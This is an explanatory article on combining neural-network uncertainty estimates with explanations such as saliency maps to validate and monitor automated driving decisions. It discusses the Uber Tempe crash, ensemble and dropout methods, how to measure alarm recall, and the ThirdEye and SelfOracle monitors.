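# Pairing uncertainty estimates with explanations to validate the safety of automated driving decisions

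## Uncertainty, explanation and safety validation in automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Someone has to judge whether an ADS is safe enough before it goes on public roads, but much of it now consists of neural networks, whose workings nobody can determine by reading the code. Researchers have developed two techniques that partly address this problem. A network can estimate its own uncertainty for each decision, and other tools can explain what the decision was based on. Several researchers propose combining the two as evidence of safety because they think each can expose failures that the other misses.

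On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the ADS detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle and as "other" (an unknown object), then classified her as a bicycle, other and a bicycle again. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history. It treated "other" objects as stationary, and it expected vehicles and bicycles to stay in the lane beside the SUV once it had briefly tracked them. The planner therefore had no predicted collision to brake for. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it treated as a static object. At 1.2 seconds, the ADS placed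 her in the SUV's path, but a built-in delay, which Uber had added to avoid false alarms, suppressed braking for one second. The SUV hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB named the human operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### Modular and end-to-end software

Uber's system was modular. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual stages: perception detects the road and the objects on it, localization determines the car's position, planning chooses a route and a trajectory, and control carries out the trajectory. Each stage passes the next one output that an engineer can inspect, such as a list of labelled objects or a predicted path. This is why investigators could reconstruct the Tempe sequence to a tenth of a second.

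An end-to-end network replaces the chain with a single learned function from sensor data to driving commands. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention an experimental Nvidia system of this type as an exception to the usual separation of perception from planning. If such a network had been driving in Tempe, the log would have contained steering and braking commands but no "bicycle" label at 2.6 seconds.

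The Tempe crash is relevant to pairing uncertainty with explanation only by analogy. The changing label was in effect a sign of uncertainty, but the path predictor treated each new label as certain. However, engineers had written that rule, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history across label changes and removed the braking delay. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software, which also had other changes, began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is evidence for better rules but doesn't show what an uncertainty alarm would have done.

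A reviewer can read an instruction to discard the history of a relabelled object and challenge it. A neural network contains no such line. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, and the decision then emerges from millions of numerical weights, none of which means much by itself. Rueß and Burton explain that the usual ways of testing software also fail for neural networks. Coverage testing checks whether a set of tests has exercised every part of a program, but a single input can satisfy the simplest version of that criterion for a network's neurons. A stricter version common in aerospace requires tests to show that each condition in a program can change the outcome by itself, and the number of cases this produces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A correct answer on one image also doesn't guarantee correct answers on nearly identical images, since changing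 one pixel is sometimes enough to change the output.

Learned components are also hard to test because their training data serve as the specification, so no written requirement defines the right output for a scene missing from the data. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* and concluded that black-box systems could not yet be certified for safety.

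### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the observations, such as glare on the lens or a cyclist at a junction who might go either way. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so enough training data can remove it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty remains. A network trained only in sunshine should have high epistemic uncertainty in snow, which is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in its training set.

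The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the cyclist's intention is unclear, the car can slow down and wait. If the network has never learned about snow, its estimate of how much to slow down is also suspect. The engineers then need either more data or a rule that keeps the car off snowy roads.

A model's stated confidence must also match how often it is right, a property called calibration. When a calibrated model makes decisions with 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. For steering angles, the network can output a range that should contain the correct angle 90% of the time, and engineers check how often it does.

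Calibration has limits, however, because it describes a set of decisions rather than any single one. A classifier that is right on 90% of images and assigns 90% confidence to every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the 10% it gets wrong. Good calibration on dry roads in daylight also does not guarantee good calibration at night in the rain.

### How a network produces an uncertainty figure

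The simplest approach is to train the network to output two numbers, a steering angle and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) notes that the predicted variance captures aleatoric uncertainty but not uncertainty about the network's own weights. To estimate this epistemic uncertainty, engineers need several predictions for the same input.

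Monte Carlo dropout gets them from one network. The method builds on dropout, a common training technique in which a random draw switches off some of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend too heavily on any of them. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train the network with dropout in the ordinary way.
2. They leave the random switching on after training, when normal practice would be to turn it off.
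3. They pass the same camera image through the network T times. Different units are off each time, so each pass gives a slightly different answer.
4. They take the mean of the answers as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty.

The theory comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They proved that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps a whole distribution over the functions that might fit the data. For a single output such as a steering angle, with ŷₜ for the answer on pass t and ȳ for the mean of all T answers, their variance is:

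Var ≈ τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − ȳ²

The last two terms are the variance of the T answers. The first term, τ⁻¹, is the inverse of the model's precision, which is calculated from the dropout probability, the amount of training data and two settings chosen in advance. Because τ⁻¹ is the same for every image, only the variance of the answers can be used to distinguish familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones.

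Suppose five passes on a gentle bend give steering angles of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 degrees. The mean is 3. The squares average 9.5, and subtracting 3² leaves a variance of 0.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 degrees. Now suppose there is an obstacle in the lane and the five passes give −10, −9, 10, 11 and 13 degrees, where negative angles are to the left. The mean is again 3, but the variance is 105.2 and the standard deviation about 10.3 degrees. Two of the angles would take the car left around the obstacle and three would take it right, but the average, which matches none of them, would send it roughly straight at the obstacle. Gal and Ghahramani warn in general terms that the distribution of answers can have several peaks, and that a mean and variance give only a glimpse of it.

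They also tried the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, where they had networks extrapolate beyond the training period. Far from the data, the standard dropout network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still absurd, but it came with a wide uncertainty band. In a car, that band would serve as a warning of the error. The experiment involved no explanations, so it is evidence only for the value of uncertainty estimates.

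A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. Engineers run all the networks on the same image and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method for this purpose. Each network in its ensemble outputs a full probability distribution and is trained with a proper scoring rule, a measure of error that favors accurate probabilities over exaggerated ones.

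With members of that sort, the total variance is the average of the variances they predict (aleatoric uncertainty) plus the variance of their mean predictions (epistemic uncertainty). If the five angles on the gentle bend came from five networks, and each network also predicted a variance of 1.5 for noise in the scene, the total would be 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

Strictly speaking, ensembles are not a Bayesian method. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) explains that their members are the solutions training happens to converge to, not draws from a properly calculated distribution over weights, though in practice they can roughly approximate one. An ensemble also requires several complete training runs, whereas Monte Carlo dropout works on any existing network trained with dropout, and its passes can run in parallel.

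### What counts as an explanation

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, use a broad definition: information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome in a form its audience can understand, whether text, speech or image. Four forms matter most for driving:

- A saliency map is a heatmap of how strongly each region of the image influenced the output. One way to make it is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the steering angle moves.
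- An explanation by named objects or concepts lists what the decision depended on, for instance "pedestrian" and "wet road", sometimes with a weight for each.
- A text explanation is a sentence, such as "slowing because the car ahead is braking".
- A counterfactual names a change to the scene that would have altered the decision: had the pedestrian been standing two metres further back, the car would have kept its speed.

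Omeiza and colleagues illustrate the need with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. Investigators would want to know what the vehicle had observed and which traffic rules and signs it had acted on. Auditors would want the same information before any accident, to check whether the system works for the right reasons.

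Such an explanation helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the decision. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful. For example, a car might stop at a red light and display "stopping because the light is red" when the network in fact responded to the brake lights of the car in front. A passenger would see nothing wrong with this explanation until the car drove through a red light on an empty road.

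An engineer could have found this out earlier by erasing the brake lights from the image, then the traffic light, and checking which edit changed the decision. Rating how convincing an explanation sounds measures only its plausibility. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could be worse than none for the investigators of Molly's accident, because it would send them after the wrong cause.

### Validation, monitoring and the safety case

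Evidence about an ADS can come from validation before approval or from runtime monitoring afterwards. In validation, engineers run the system through recorded, simulated and real traffic to judge whether it is fit for its intended use. A runtime monitor tracks the system in operation and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It can use an uncertainty figure, a saliency map or both. Kuznietsov and colleagues likewise treat interpretable validation and interpretable monitoring as separate contributions that explanations can make.

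Validators can spend a night running a large ensemble over one difficult scene and have people study the heatmaps, whereas a monitor has to work within a fraction of a second and without human review. Somebody must also set the monitor's alarm threshold. Setting it too high lowers recall, the share of real failures that trigger an alarm, while setting it too low makes the car brake unnecessarily. Uber's one-second suppression of braking was a response to concern about false alarms.

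An alarm must also trigger a response. Rueß and Burton describe a monitor that checks each action the learned component proposes and, if the action looks unsafe, switches control to a simpler channel built by traditional methods.

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A second standard, ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise without any fault, when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The Tempe crash looks like a SOTIF case because the NTSB found that the ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A neural network's misreading of a scene is usually a SOTIF hazard too, since nothing in the network has broken. SOTIF requires a quantitative acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard, but Kuznietsov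 and colleagues note that it does not specify these for AI-based functions.

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Older safety standards largely require developers to show that they followed a prescribed process, whereas a safety case must show that the product itself is safe. Rueß and Burton sketch a safety case for an autonomous spacecraft, with separate branches for the planning software, the neural networks that handle perception, and the enforcement of safety goals during operation. Evidence from before launch supports the first two branches, and evidence from runtime monitoring supports the third.

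They also show how an uncertainty estimate could enter the argument as a number. If faults in perception are the only possible cause of a system failure, then:

P(failure) = P(failure | perception faulty) × P(perception faulty)

Suppose, with invented figures, that perception is faulty on one trip in 1,000 and that one such fault in 50 leads to unsafe behaviour. The system then fails on one trip in 50,000. An ensemble or a similar method could estimate how often perception is faulty. However, the assumption is strong and would have failed in Tempe, where the rules for predicting paths turned an unstable label into a collision course. If the ensemble is overconfident, the calculated failure rate will also be too low by the same factor. Rueß and Burton themselves caution that existing methods for quantifying confidence in a safety argument can give implausible results.

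Explanations would contribute to a safety case differently, by helping in the search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. For example, a heatmap that highlights a billboard is a defeater for the claim that the network steers by the lane markings. No overall accuracy figure would have revealed this problem.

### Two blind spots

One reason to pair uncertainty estimates with explanations is that each has a known way of failing. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. Many networks end in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people often treat the largest of these numbers as the model's confidence. Gal and Ghahramani show that this is a mistake because the fitted function extrapolates for inputs far from the training data, and the softmax can then assign a class a probability of 1 with no evidence to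 support it.

Comparing several outputs reduces this problem but does not remove it. Five networks trained on the same recordings can all have the same gap in what they learned. Suppose a road bends sharply, the correct steering angle is 12 degrees, and the networks output 2.9, 3, 3, 3 and 3.1. The variance is 0.004, far lower than on the gentle bend, but the car leaves its lane. A heatmap might reveal the error if it showed that all five networks were following a line of fresh tar instead of the edge of the road.

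Explanations have the opposite weakness, because they can look sound when the decision is not. Some are unfaithful, as with the red light, but a faithful explanation can also mislead if it is coarse. A heatmap centred on a pedestrian shows that those pixels mattered, but not whether the network took her for a person walking or a stationary object. Such a heatmap for the Uber vehicle might well have looked reassuring, since the sensors had detected the woman in good time and the software's error was in predicting what she would do next. Disagreement among several predictions of her path might have signalled a problem that the heatmap could not show.

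All of this supports the pairing only if the two signals fail on different scenes, and they may not. On the unfamiliar bend where five networks agree on the wrong steering angle, the explanation could also be a tidy heatmap over the road ahead. It would then add no value, because it would miss the same failures as the uncertainty estimate.

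## Ways to pair the two, and how to test whether the pair catches more

Engineers can attach an uncertainty estimate to an explanation, explain where the uncertainty comes from, or use uncertainty estimates and explanations as separate alarms. Separate alarms are the most direct way to try to catch more failures, and the easiest to test, because each failure either sets off an alarm or doesn't.

### Uncertainty attached to an explanation

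Explanations can be wrong, so it helps passengers to know how far to trust each one. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) describes a model that predicts a car's action and gives the reason in a sentence. When the car stopped behind another vehicle at a red light, the model identified the traffic light as the cause. But its accuracy on test data was only 75%.

*Show or Suppress?* (2021) calculates a spread for simple explanations that multiply each input by a weight. Suppose the gap to the car ahead has a weight of −0.2 in a decision about braking, and the sensor measures the gap as 20 metres, give or take 5. The gap then contributes −4, give or take 1. For less regular errors, the method draws many plausible input values at random and recalculates the contribution for each. This spread reflects only sensor error, so it would not reveal that a network had not been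 trained on snow. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies this kind of pairing to driving.

### An explanation of the uncertainty

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, trace the disagreement within an ensemble back to parts of the input. Their method has three steps:

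1. Engineers explain each network's output separately, using a technique that divides the output among the parts of the input so that the contributions add up to the output.
2. For each part, they calculate how much its contribution varies from network to network.
3. For each pair of parts, they calculate the covariance, which is positive if the two contributions tend to rise and fall together across the networks and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

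Writing rᵢ for the contribution of part i, the ensemble's variance is then:

s² = Σᵢ Var(rᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Take the earlier example of an obstacle in the lane, where five networks gave steering angles with a variance of 105.2. Suppose each angle splits into a contribution from the lane markings and one from the obstacle:

| Network | Lane markings | Obstacle | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
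| 1 | 2 | −12 | −10 |
| 2 | 3 | −12 | −9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Variance | 0.4 | 96.4 | 105.2 |

The obstacle accounts for 96.4 of the total and the lane markings for 0.4. Their covariance of 4.2 counts twice and supplies the remaining 8.4. An ordinary heatmap of the average angle would highlight the lane markings and leave the obstacle blank, because the obstacle contributes 0 degrees on average.

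Bley and colleagues tested whether such explanations are faithful by removing input features in ranked order and recording how quickly the uncertainty fell. Across seven datasets, the best version of their method scored 0.269 on average, where lower is better. Applying the same underlying technique directly to the variance scored 0.288, so the gain was modest. A simpler gradient-based method did much worse, at 0.482.

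However, this kind of explanation reveals little when the networks agree. On the sharp bend where all five networks agreed on the wrong angle, the contributions must add up to a variance of only 0.004. The variances of the individual contributions can still be large if some networks rely on the edge of the road and others on a line of tar but all arrive at the same angle, because negative covariances can cancel them out. An engineer who looked at those variances separately would see that the networks relied on different features. If all five rely on the tar, the variances won't reveal the mistake.

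Another approach is to look for a change to the input that would lower the model's uncertainty. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) uses a second network that compresses each input into a short code and can turn codes back into realistic inputs. The algorithm starts from the code of an uncertain input and adjusts it step by step to minimize the model's uncertainty plus the distance from the original. If the model is uncertain about a cyclist at a junction, the result might be the same scene with the cyclist's arm out to signal a turn.

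Antorán and colleagues also ran a user study in which machine-learning students predicted whether a model would be certain about a new case. Students who saw CLUE's examples were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for those shown randomly chosen examples and 53% for those shown examples made with a gradient method. Each group had only ten people, and the cases concerned law school admission tests and criminal reoffending. The study supports the idea that people can learn to predict when a model will be unsure, but it did not test whether they can catch the model's failures.

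Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They altered patches of images of handwritten digits and expected those patches to rank higher as sources of uncertainty, but on average the patches ranked lower with every method they tried. The choice of explanation technique also matters, because the covariance calculation needs contributions that add up properly. LIME and SHAP, two popular techniques based on random sampling, don't meet its conditions. Repeating the calculation with them for the same input on wine data produced almost unrelated rankings.

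None of these three experiments used driving data, and Bley and colleagues mention driving only as a motivation. However, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses a closely related problem with a monitor based on fuzzy logic, so the idea has some precedent in driving.

### Two parallel alarms

Engineers can set a threshold on an uncertainty estimate directly, but they first have to convert a heatmap into a number. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, did this for three end-to-end planners that turn images from six cameras into a planned path. They measured how concentrated each heatmap was over all the images, how tightly it clustered within each image, and how unevenly it was spread across the cameras. They hypothesized that a planner relying on one small area is more likely to go wrong.

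The test of the combined score used recorded drives and counted a collision whenever the planned path overlapped an obstacle. The score had an average AUROC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen collision scored higher than a randomly chosen safe case 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations took about 3 to 21 minutes per sample, depending on the planner, so for now the alarm is usable in validation but not on the road. The experiment also supports only one half of the pair, because its main comparison was with facts about the scene, such as the number of visible objects.

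A decision can be confident or unsure, and the reason for it can be sound or unsound. Each combination sets off different alarms:

| Decision and reason | Driving example | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, sound | The networks agree on stopping, and the red light is what makes them stop | Neither |
| Confident, unsound | The networks agree on speeding up because they misread a speed limit | Explanation only |
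| Unsure, sound | The networks respond to a cyclist who might turn, but disagree about what to do | Uncertainty only |
| Unsure, unsound | On a snowy road, the networks disagree and steer by a snowbank | Both |

The case for adding explanations to an uncertainty alarm depends mostly on the second row. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a possible example. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. The paper suggests that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have prompted someone in the car to intervene. It gives no figure for the car's confidence, so the example fits the second row only if that confidence was high.

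A heatmap would probably have highlighted the sign, as it should, and given no hint of the error. The sentence exposes the error, but only to a passenger who knows the real speed limit or a monitor that can check the stated limit against a map.

There is better evidence that a network's predictions can rest on unsound reasoning without anyone noticing. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) examined models that are supposed to consider how people interact when predicting where they will move next. When trained on popular datasets, the models did not use the interactions at all. The analysis did not use uncertainty estimates, so it does not show whether an uncertainty alarm would have caught the problem.

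Driving systems can fail even when their estimated uncertainty is low. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), simulated cars failed (crashed, left the road or did not finish) in 15.0% of the most uncertain tenth of episodes and 1.0% of the least uncertain tenth. Uncertainty was therefore a good guide to risk, but the least uncertain tenth of the roughly 113,000 episodes still contained about 114 failures. The experiment did not use explanations, so nobody knows how many of those failures had a visibly unsound reason.

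Failures are still possible in the first row, which neither alarm covers. For example, a car might recognize a pedestrian and brake for her, with all its networks in agreement, but brake too late for a wet road.

### How much a second alarm can add

Suppose one alarm catches a share p of all failures, another catches a share q, and both catch a share r. The share that at least one alarm catches is p + q − r, since adding p and q counts the overlap twice.

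The overlap r can't be larger than the smaller of p and q. In that case the weaker alarm catches nothing new, and the joint recall is max(p, q). If the alarms overlap as little as possible, the joint recall is p + q, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. So:

max(p, q) ≤ joint recall ≤ min(1, p + q)

If the two alarms have recalls p and q and their misses are independent, they both miss the same case with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so their joint recall is p + q − pq.

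If an uncertainty alarm has a recall of 80% and an explanation alarm has a recall of 60%, then out of 100 failures the uncertainty alarm misses 20 and the explanation alarm misses 40. If the explanation alarm also misses all 20 of the failures that the uncertainty alarm misses, the pair catches 80 and the explanation alarm adds nothing. If it catches all 20, the pair catches all 100. If the misses are independent, both alarms miss 8 failures (20% of 40%) and the pair catches 92.

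The two recalls alone therefore don't show whether the second alarm is useful. The same bounds apply to the recalls measured for heatmaps and ensembles on simulated steering networks. To narrow the bounds, researchers have to report which failures each alarm caught.

### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

False alarms combine in the same way. If each alarm goes off in 5% of safe scenes, at least one goes off in 5% to 10% of them, or 9.75% if the false alarms are independent. Engineers could instead require both alarms to fire. This would reduce false alarms, but recall in the example above would be only 40% to 60%.

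The extra false alarms matter because a single alarm also catches more failures when it goes off more often. Yang and colleagues used their heatmap score to find the 10% of samples in which the planned path was furthest from the recorded one. Flagging the top 10% of scores caught 40% to 42% of them, and flagging the top 20% caught 61% to 64%, but the share of other samples flagged by mistake rose from roughly 7% to 15%. To be worth adding, a second alarm that doubled the false-alarm rate would have to increase the share of failures caught by more than about 20 percentage points.

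For a fair comparison, engineers fix the false-alarm rate in advance, say at 5% of safe scenes. They set the uncertainty threshold to reach 5% by itself and do the same for the explanation score. They then choose stricter thresholds for the pair, so that the two alarms together also reach 5%. They compare the three recalls on scenes that they did not use to set the thresholds, because the pair has two thresholds to adjust and can more easily overfit to one dataset.

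McNemar's test can show whether a difference in recall is likely to be luck. It uses only the failures that one method caught and the other missed. Suppose that, at equal false-alarm rates, the pair catches 12 failures that uncertainty alone misses, but misses 4 that uncertainty alone catches. If the two methods were equally good, either one would be equally likely to be the method that caught each of these 16 failures. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would then happen about 8% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the pair is better. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would happen only about 0.7% of the time, so a convincing test needs a lot of failures. The failures also need to be separate events, so fifty video frames from one crash count as one failure.

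The test isn't useful if engineers add a second alarm without changing the first one's threshold. The pair then catches everything the first alarm catches, so its recall can't be lower, even if the second alarm goes off at random.

Researchers don't need thresholds to measure what a second signal adds. They can fit one model that predicts failure from the first signal and another that uses both, then compare the two on new scenes. Yang and colleagues did this with facts about the scene as the first signal and heatmap statistics as the second. The facts alone gave an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.61, and adding the heatmap statistics raised it to between 0.79 and 0.80. The heatmap statistics alone gave 0.76 to 0.78, and adding the facts raised that by less than 0.04.

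How much a signal adds therefore depends heavily on what is already in use. Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to testing the pair, but a real test would need an uncertainty estimate as the first signal. A 2026 audit of monitors for motion planners examines this added value.

### Two signals from one network

The main objection to pairing uncertainty estimates with explanations is that both usually come from the same network. If the network has learned to steer by lines of tar, the weights that produce the steering angle also produce the uncertainty estimate and the heatmap. There is then little reason to expect the two alarms to miss errors independently, and their true joint recall may be close to that of the better alarm alone.

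Engineers normally look for independence in components that work differently. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors, a camera, a lidar and a radar, detect a pedestrian. Their chances of missing the pedestrian are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, respectively. The framework assumes independent failures in a first analysis because the sensors use different physical principles. At least two sensors would then miss the pedestrian about once in 91,000 cases. If instead the better sensors missed only pedestrians that the worse ones also missed, at least two would miss once in 501 cases. Assuming independence therefore makes the system look about 180 times safer, and there is much less reason to assume it for two readings of one network than for a camera and a radar.

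*Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) offers some evidence from outside driving. It examined a network that corrects gyroscope readings and outputs a variance. The correction and the variance depended on the same inputs, above all one axis of the gyroscope. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because outputs that share inputs can still go wrong at different times. The variance was also an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement within an ensemble might behave differently.

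Supporters of the pair can reply that an explanation may help engineers diagnose a failure even if it never detects one. On a snowy road, an uncertainty alarm signals that something is wrong, and an explanation might help engineers decide whether to collect more pictures of snowbanks or of faded lane markings. Sometimes the failure itself alerts them to the problem. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal theory of causation to explain failures after they happen, and demonstrates the approach on a car controlled by a neural network. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) evaluates explanations of failures in two driving simulators and discusses how to use them to avoid failures.

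I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it changes what the pair is evidence for.

Developers need recall figures to claim in a safety case that the monitor catches failures. Diagnosis supports a different claim, that they can find and fix the causes. The most concrete support for this second claim comes from Bley and colleagues, who trained an ensemble to classify faces as male or female without showing it anyone in glasses. When the test images included people in glasses, the uncertainty heatmaps highlighted the glasses. Further training on the missing photographs reduced that uncertainty and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. But Bley and colleagues had left out the photographs with glasses themselves, so they knew what the heatmaps should highlight, while engineers investigating a real crash would not.

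## Steering networks in simulation, watched by heatmaps and by ensembles

Researchers have tested heatmap alarms and uncertainty alarms on the same failures, using a small steering network in a driving simulator. They compared the alarms with each other but did not test them in combination. The published recalls still put bounds on the share of failures the two could have caught together, and in one condition they imply that the heatmaps caught some failures that an ensemble missed.

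The steering network is DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that takes an image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side. It learns by imitating recordings of a human driver. It then drives around a closed track in the Udacity simulator at up to 30 mph, and a failure usually means the car leaves the road.

### Two earlier monitors

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made an early attempt to predict steering errors from heatmaps. They trained a steering network on 54,000 camera images, produced a saliency map for each image, and trained a second network to predict the size of the steering network's error from the map alone. They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe.

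On gentle curves, with steering wheel angles of up to 30 degrees, the second network caught 42% of the unsafe errors when trained on heatmaps and 18% when trained on camera images. For angles of 30 to 60 degrees, the figures were 56% and 51%, and on sharper turns both versions caught 68%. The heatmaps therefore contained useful information about errors, but Mohseni and colleagues gave no false-alarm rates, so the extra detections might be due to more frequent alarms. They also did not compare the heatmaps with an uncertainty estimate.

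Their method also needs examples of errors to learn from. Developers can't collect examples of every failure in advance, so later monitors learn only what normal driving looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, which checks camera images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests an out-of-distribution input.

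SelfOracle sets its alarm threshold by fitting a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. In one example, the fitted distribution had a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, so the mean error was 15/392, or about 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the value that 1% of errors would exceed under the fitted distribution, which is about 0.065 here.

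The best versions of SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead. On DAVE-2, one version caught 149 of 196 failures (76%) with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, and 107 (55%) with it set for 1%. At the 5% setting, the alarm went off in 4% of safe periods in sunshine. In unfamiliar weather and light it went off in 13% of them, because the images looked strange even when the car was driving safely.

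SelfOracle examines only the images that go into the steering network, not the network itself. If a badly trained network drives off a sunny road, the images look normal until the car is already leaving the lane.

### How ThirdEye turns a heatmap into an alarm

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, tried to close this gap with a monitor that uses heatmaps of the steering network itself. It works in five steps:

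1. For each image from normal driving, the monitor calculates how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. These values can differ sharply between almost identical images, so a technique called SmoothGrad adds random noise to 20 copies of the image, makes a map for each and averages the maps.
2. It reduces each map to a single score. One version uses the map's average brightness, another the change from the previous map, and another the error of an autoencoder that has learned to rebuild normal heatmaps.
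3. It divides the drive into short windows and keeps the highest score in each, or in some versions the mean.
4. It fits a Gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, which should produce false alarms in 5% of normal windows.
5. During a drive, it raises an alarm when a window's score exceeds the threshold.

The version based on change relies on a confident network's heatmap staying fairly stable from one image to the next. The formula printed in the paper averages the signed differences between two maps, which is the same as subtracting one map's average brightness from the other's. A bright patch that moved from the lane markings to the trees without dimming would therefore not affect the score. The software may treat signs differently, since a Gamma distribution requires positive scores.

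None of the three scores checks whether the bright pixels belong to something that should matter for steering. ThirdEye detects unusual heatmaps, so it can catch a confident decision made for an unsound reason only if that reason is also new. If a network steers by a line of tar on every normal lap, heatmaps centred on the tar count as normal and ThirdEye raises no alarm.

### ThirdEye against SelfOracle

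Stocco and colleagues tested the monitor on 71 recorded laps containing 349 failures. About a third of the failures came from bad weather or darkness. The rest came from mutated networks driving in sunshine. These were copies of DAVE-2 that a tool had deliberately damaged, for example by mislabelling training data or choosing a poor learning rate. For each failure, the researchers checked whether the alarm went off in a one-second window one, two or three seconds before it. Earlier work in the simulator had found that three seconds was enough to prevent a failure at 30 mph.

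They measured recall and also precision, the share of alarms that were correct. To combine the two they used the F3 score:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

F3 gives recall nine times the weight of precision, on the grounds that a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm. A monitor with 100% recall and 50% precision scores 91 out of 100, while one with 50% recall and 100% precision scores 53.

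The table gives averages over all conditions and lead times, with the highest score in each window:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, average brightness | 55% | 89% | 83 |
| ThirdEye, change between maps | 44% | 99% | 85 |
| ThirdEye, autoencoder error | 44% | 96% | 85 |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 86% | 57 |

The F3 scores in the last column are averages over the conditions, so they don't follow exactly from the average precision and recall. However, the gap is large for SelfOracle in the most severe weather, where its average precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of 68 by the formula, but the published score is 33. ThirdEye's published scores in the same weather are all within seven points of the calculated values. If SelfOracle's score were 68 instead of 33, its overall average would be 69, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to 16.

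ThirdEye did best on the mutated networks, where the version based on change caught essentially every failure. In one example, a mutated network missed a right-hand bend and drove off the road in sunshine. ThirdEye's heatmap-based score spiked a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's crossed its threshold only afterwards. SelfOracle's score measures how strange the image is, though, so the example doesn't show that heatmaps catch failures that the network's uncertainty would miss.

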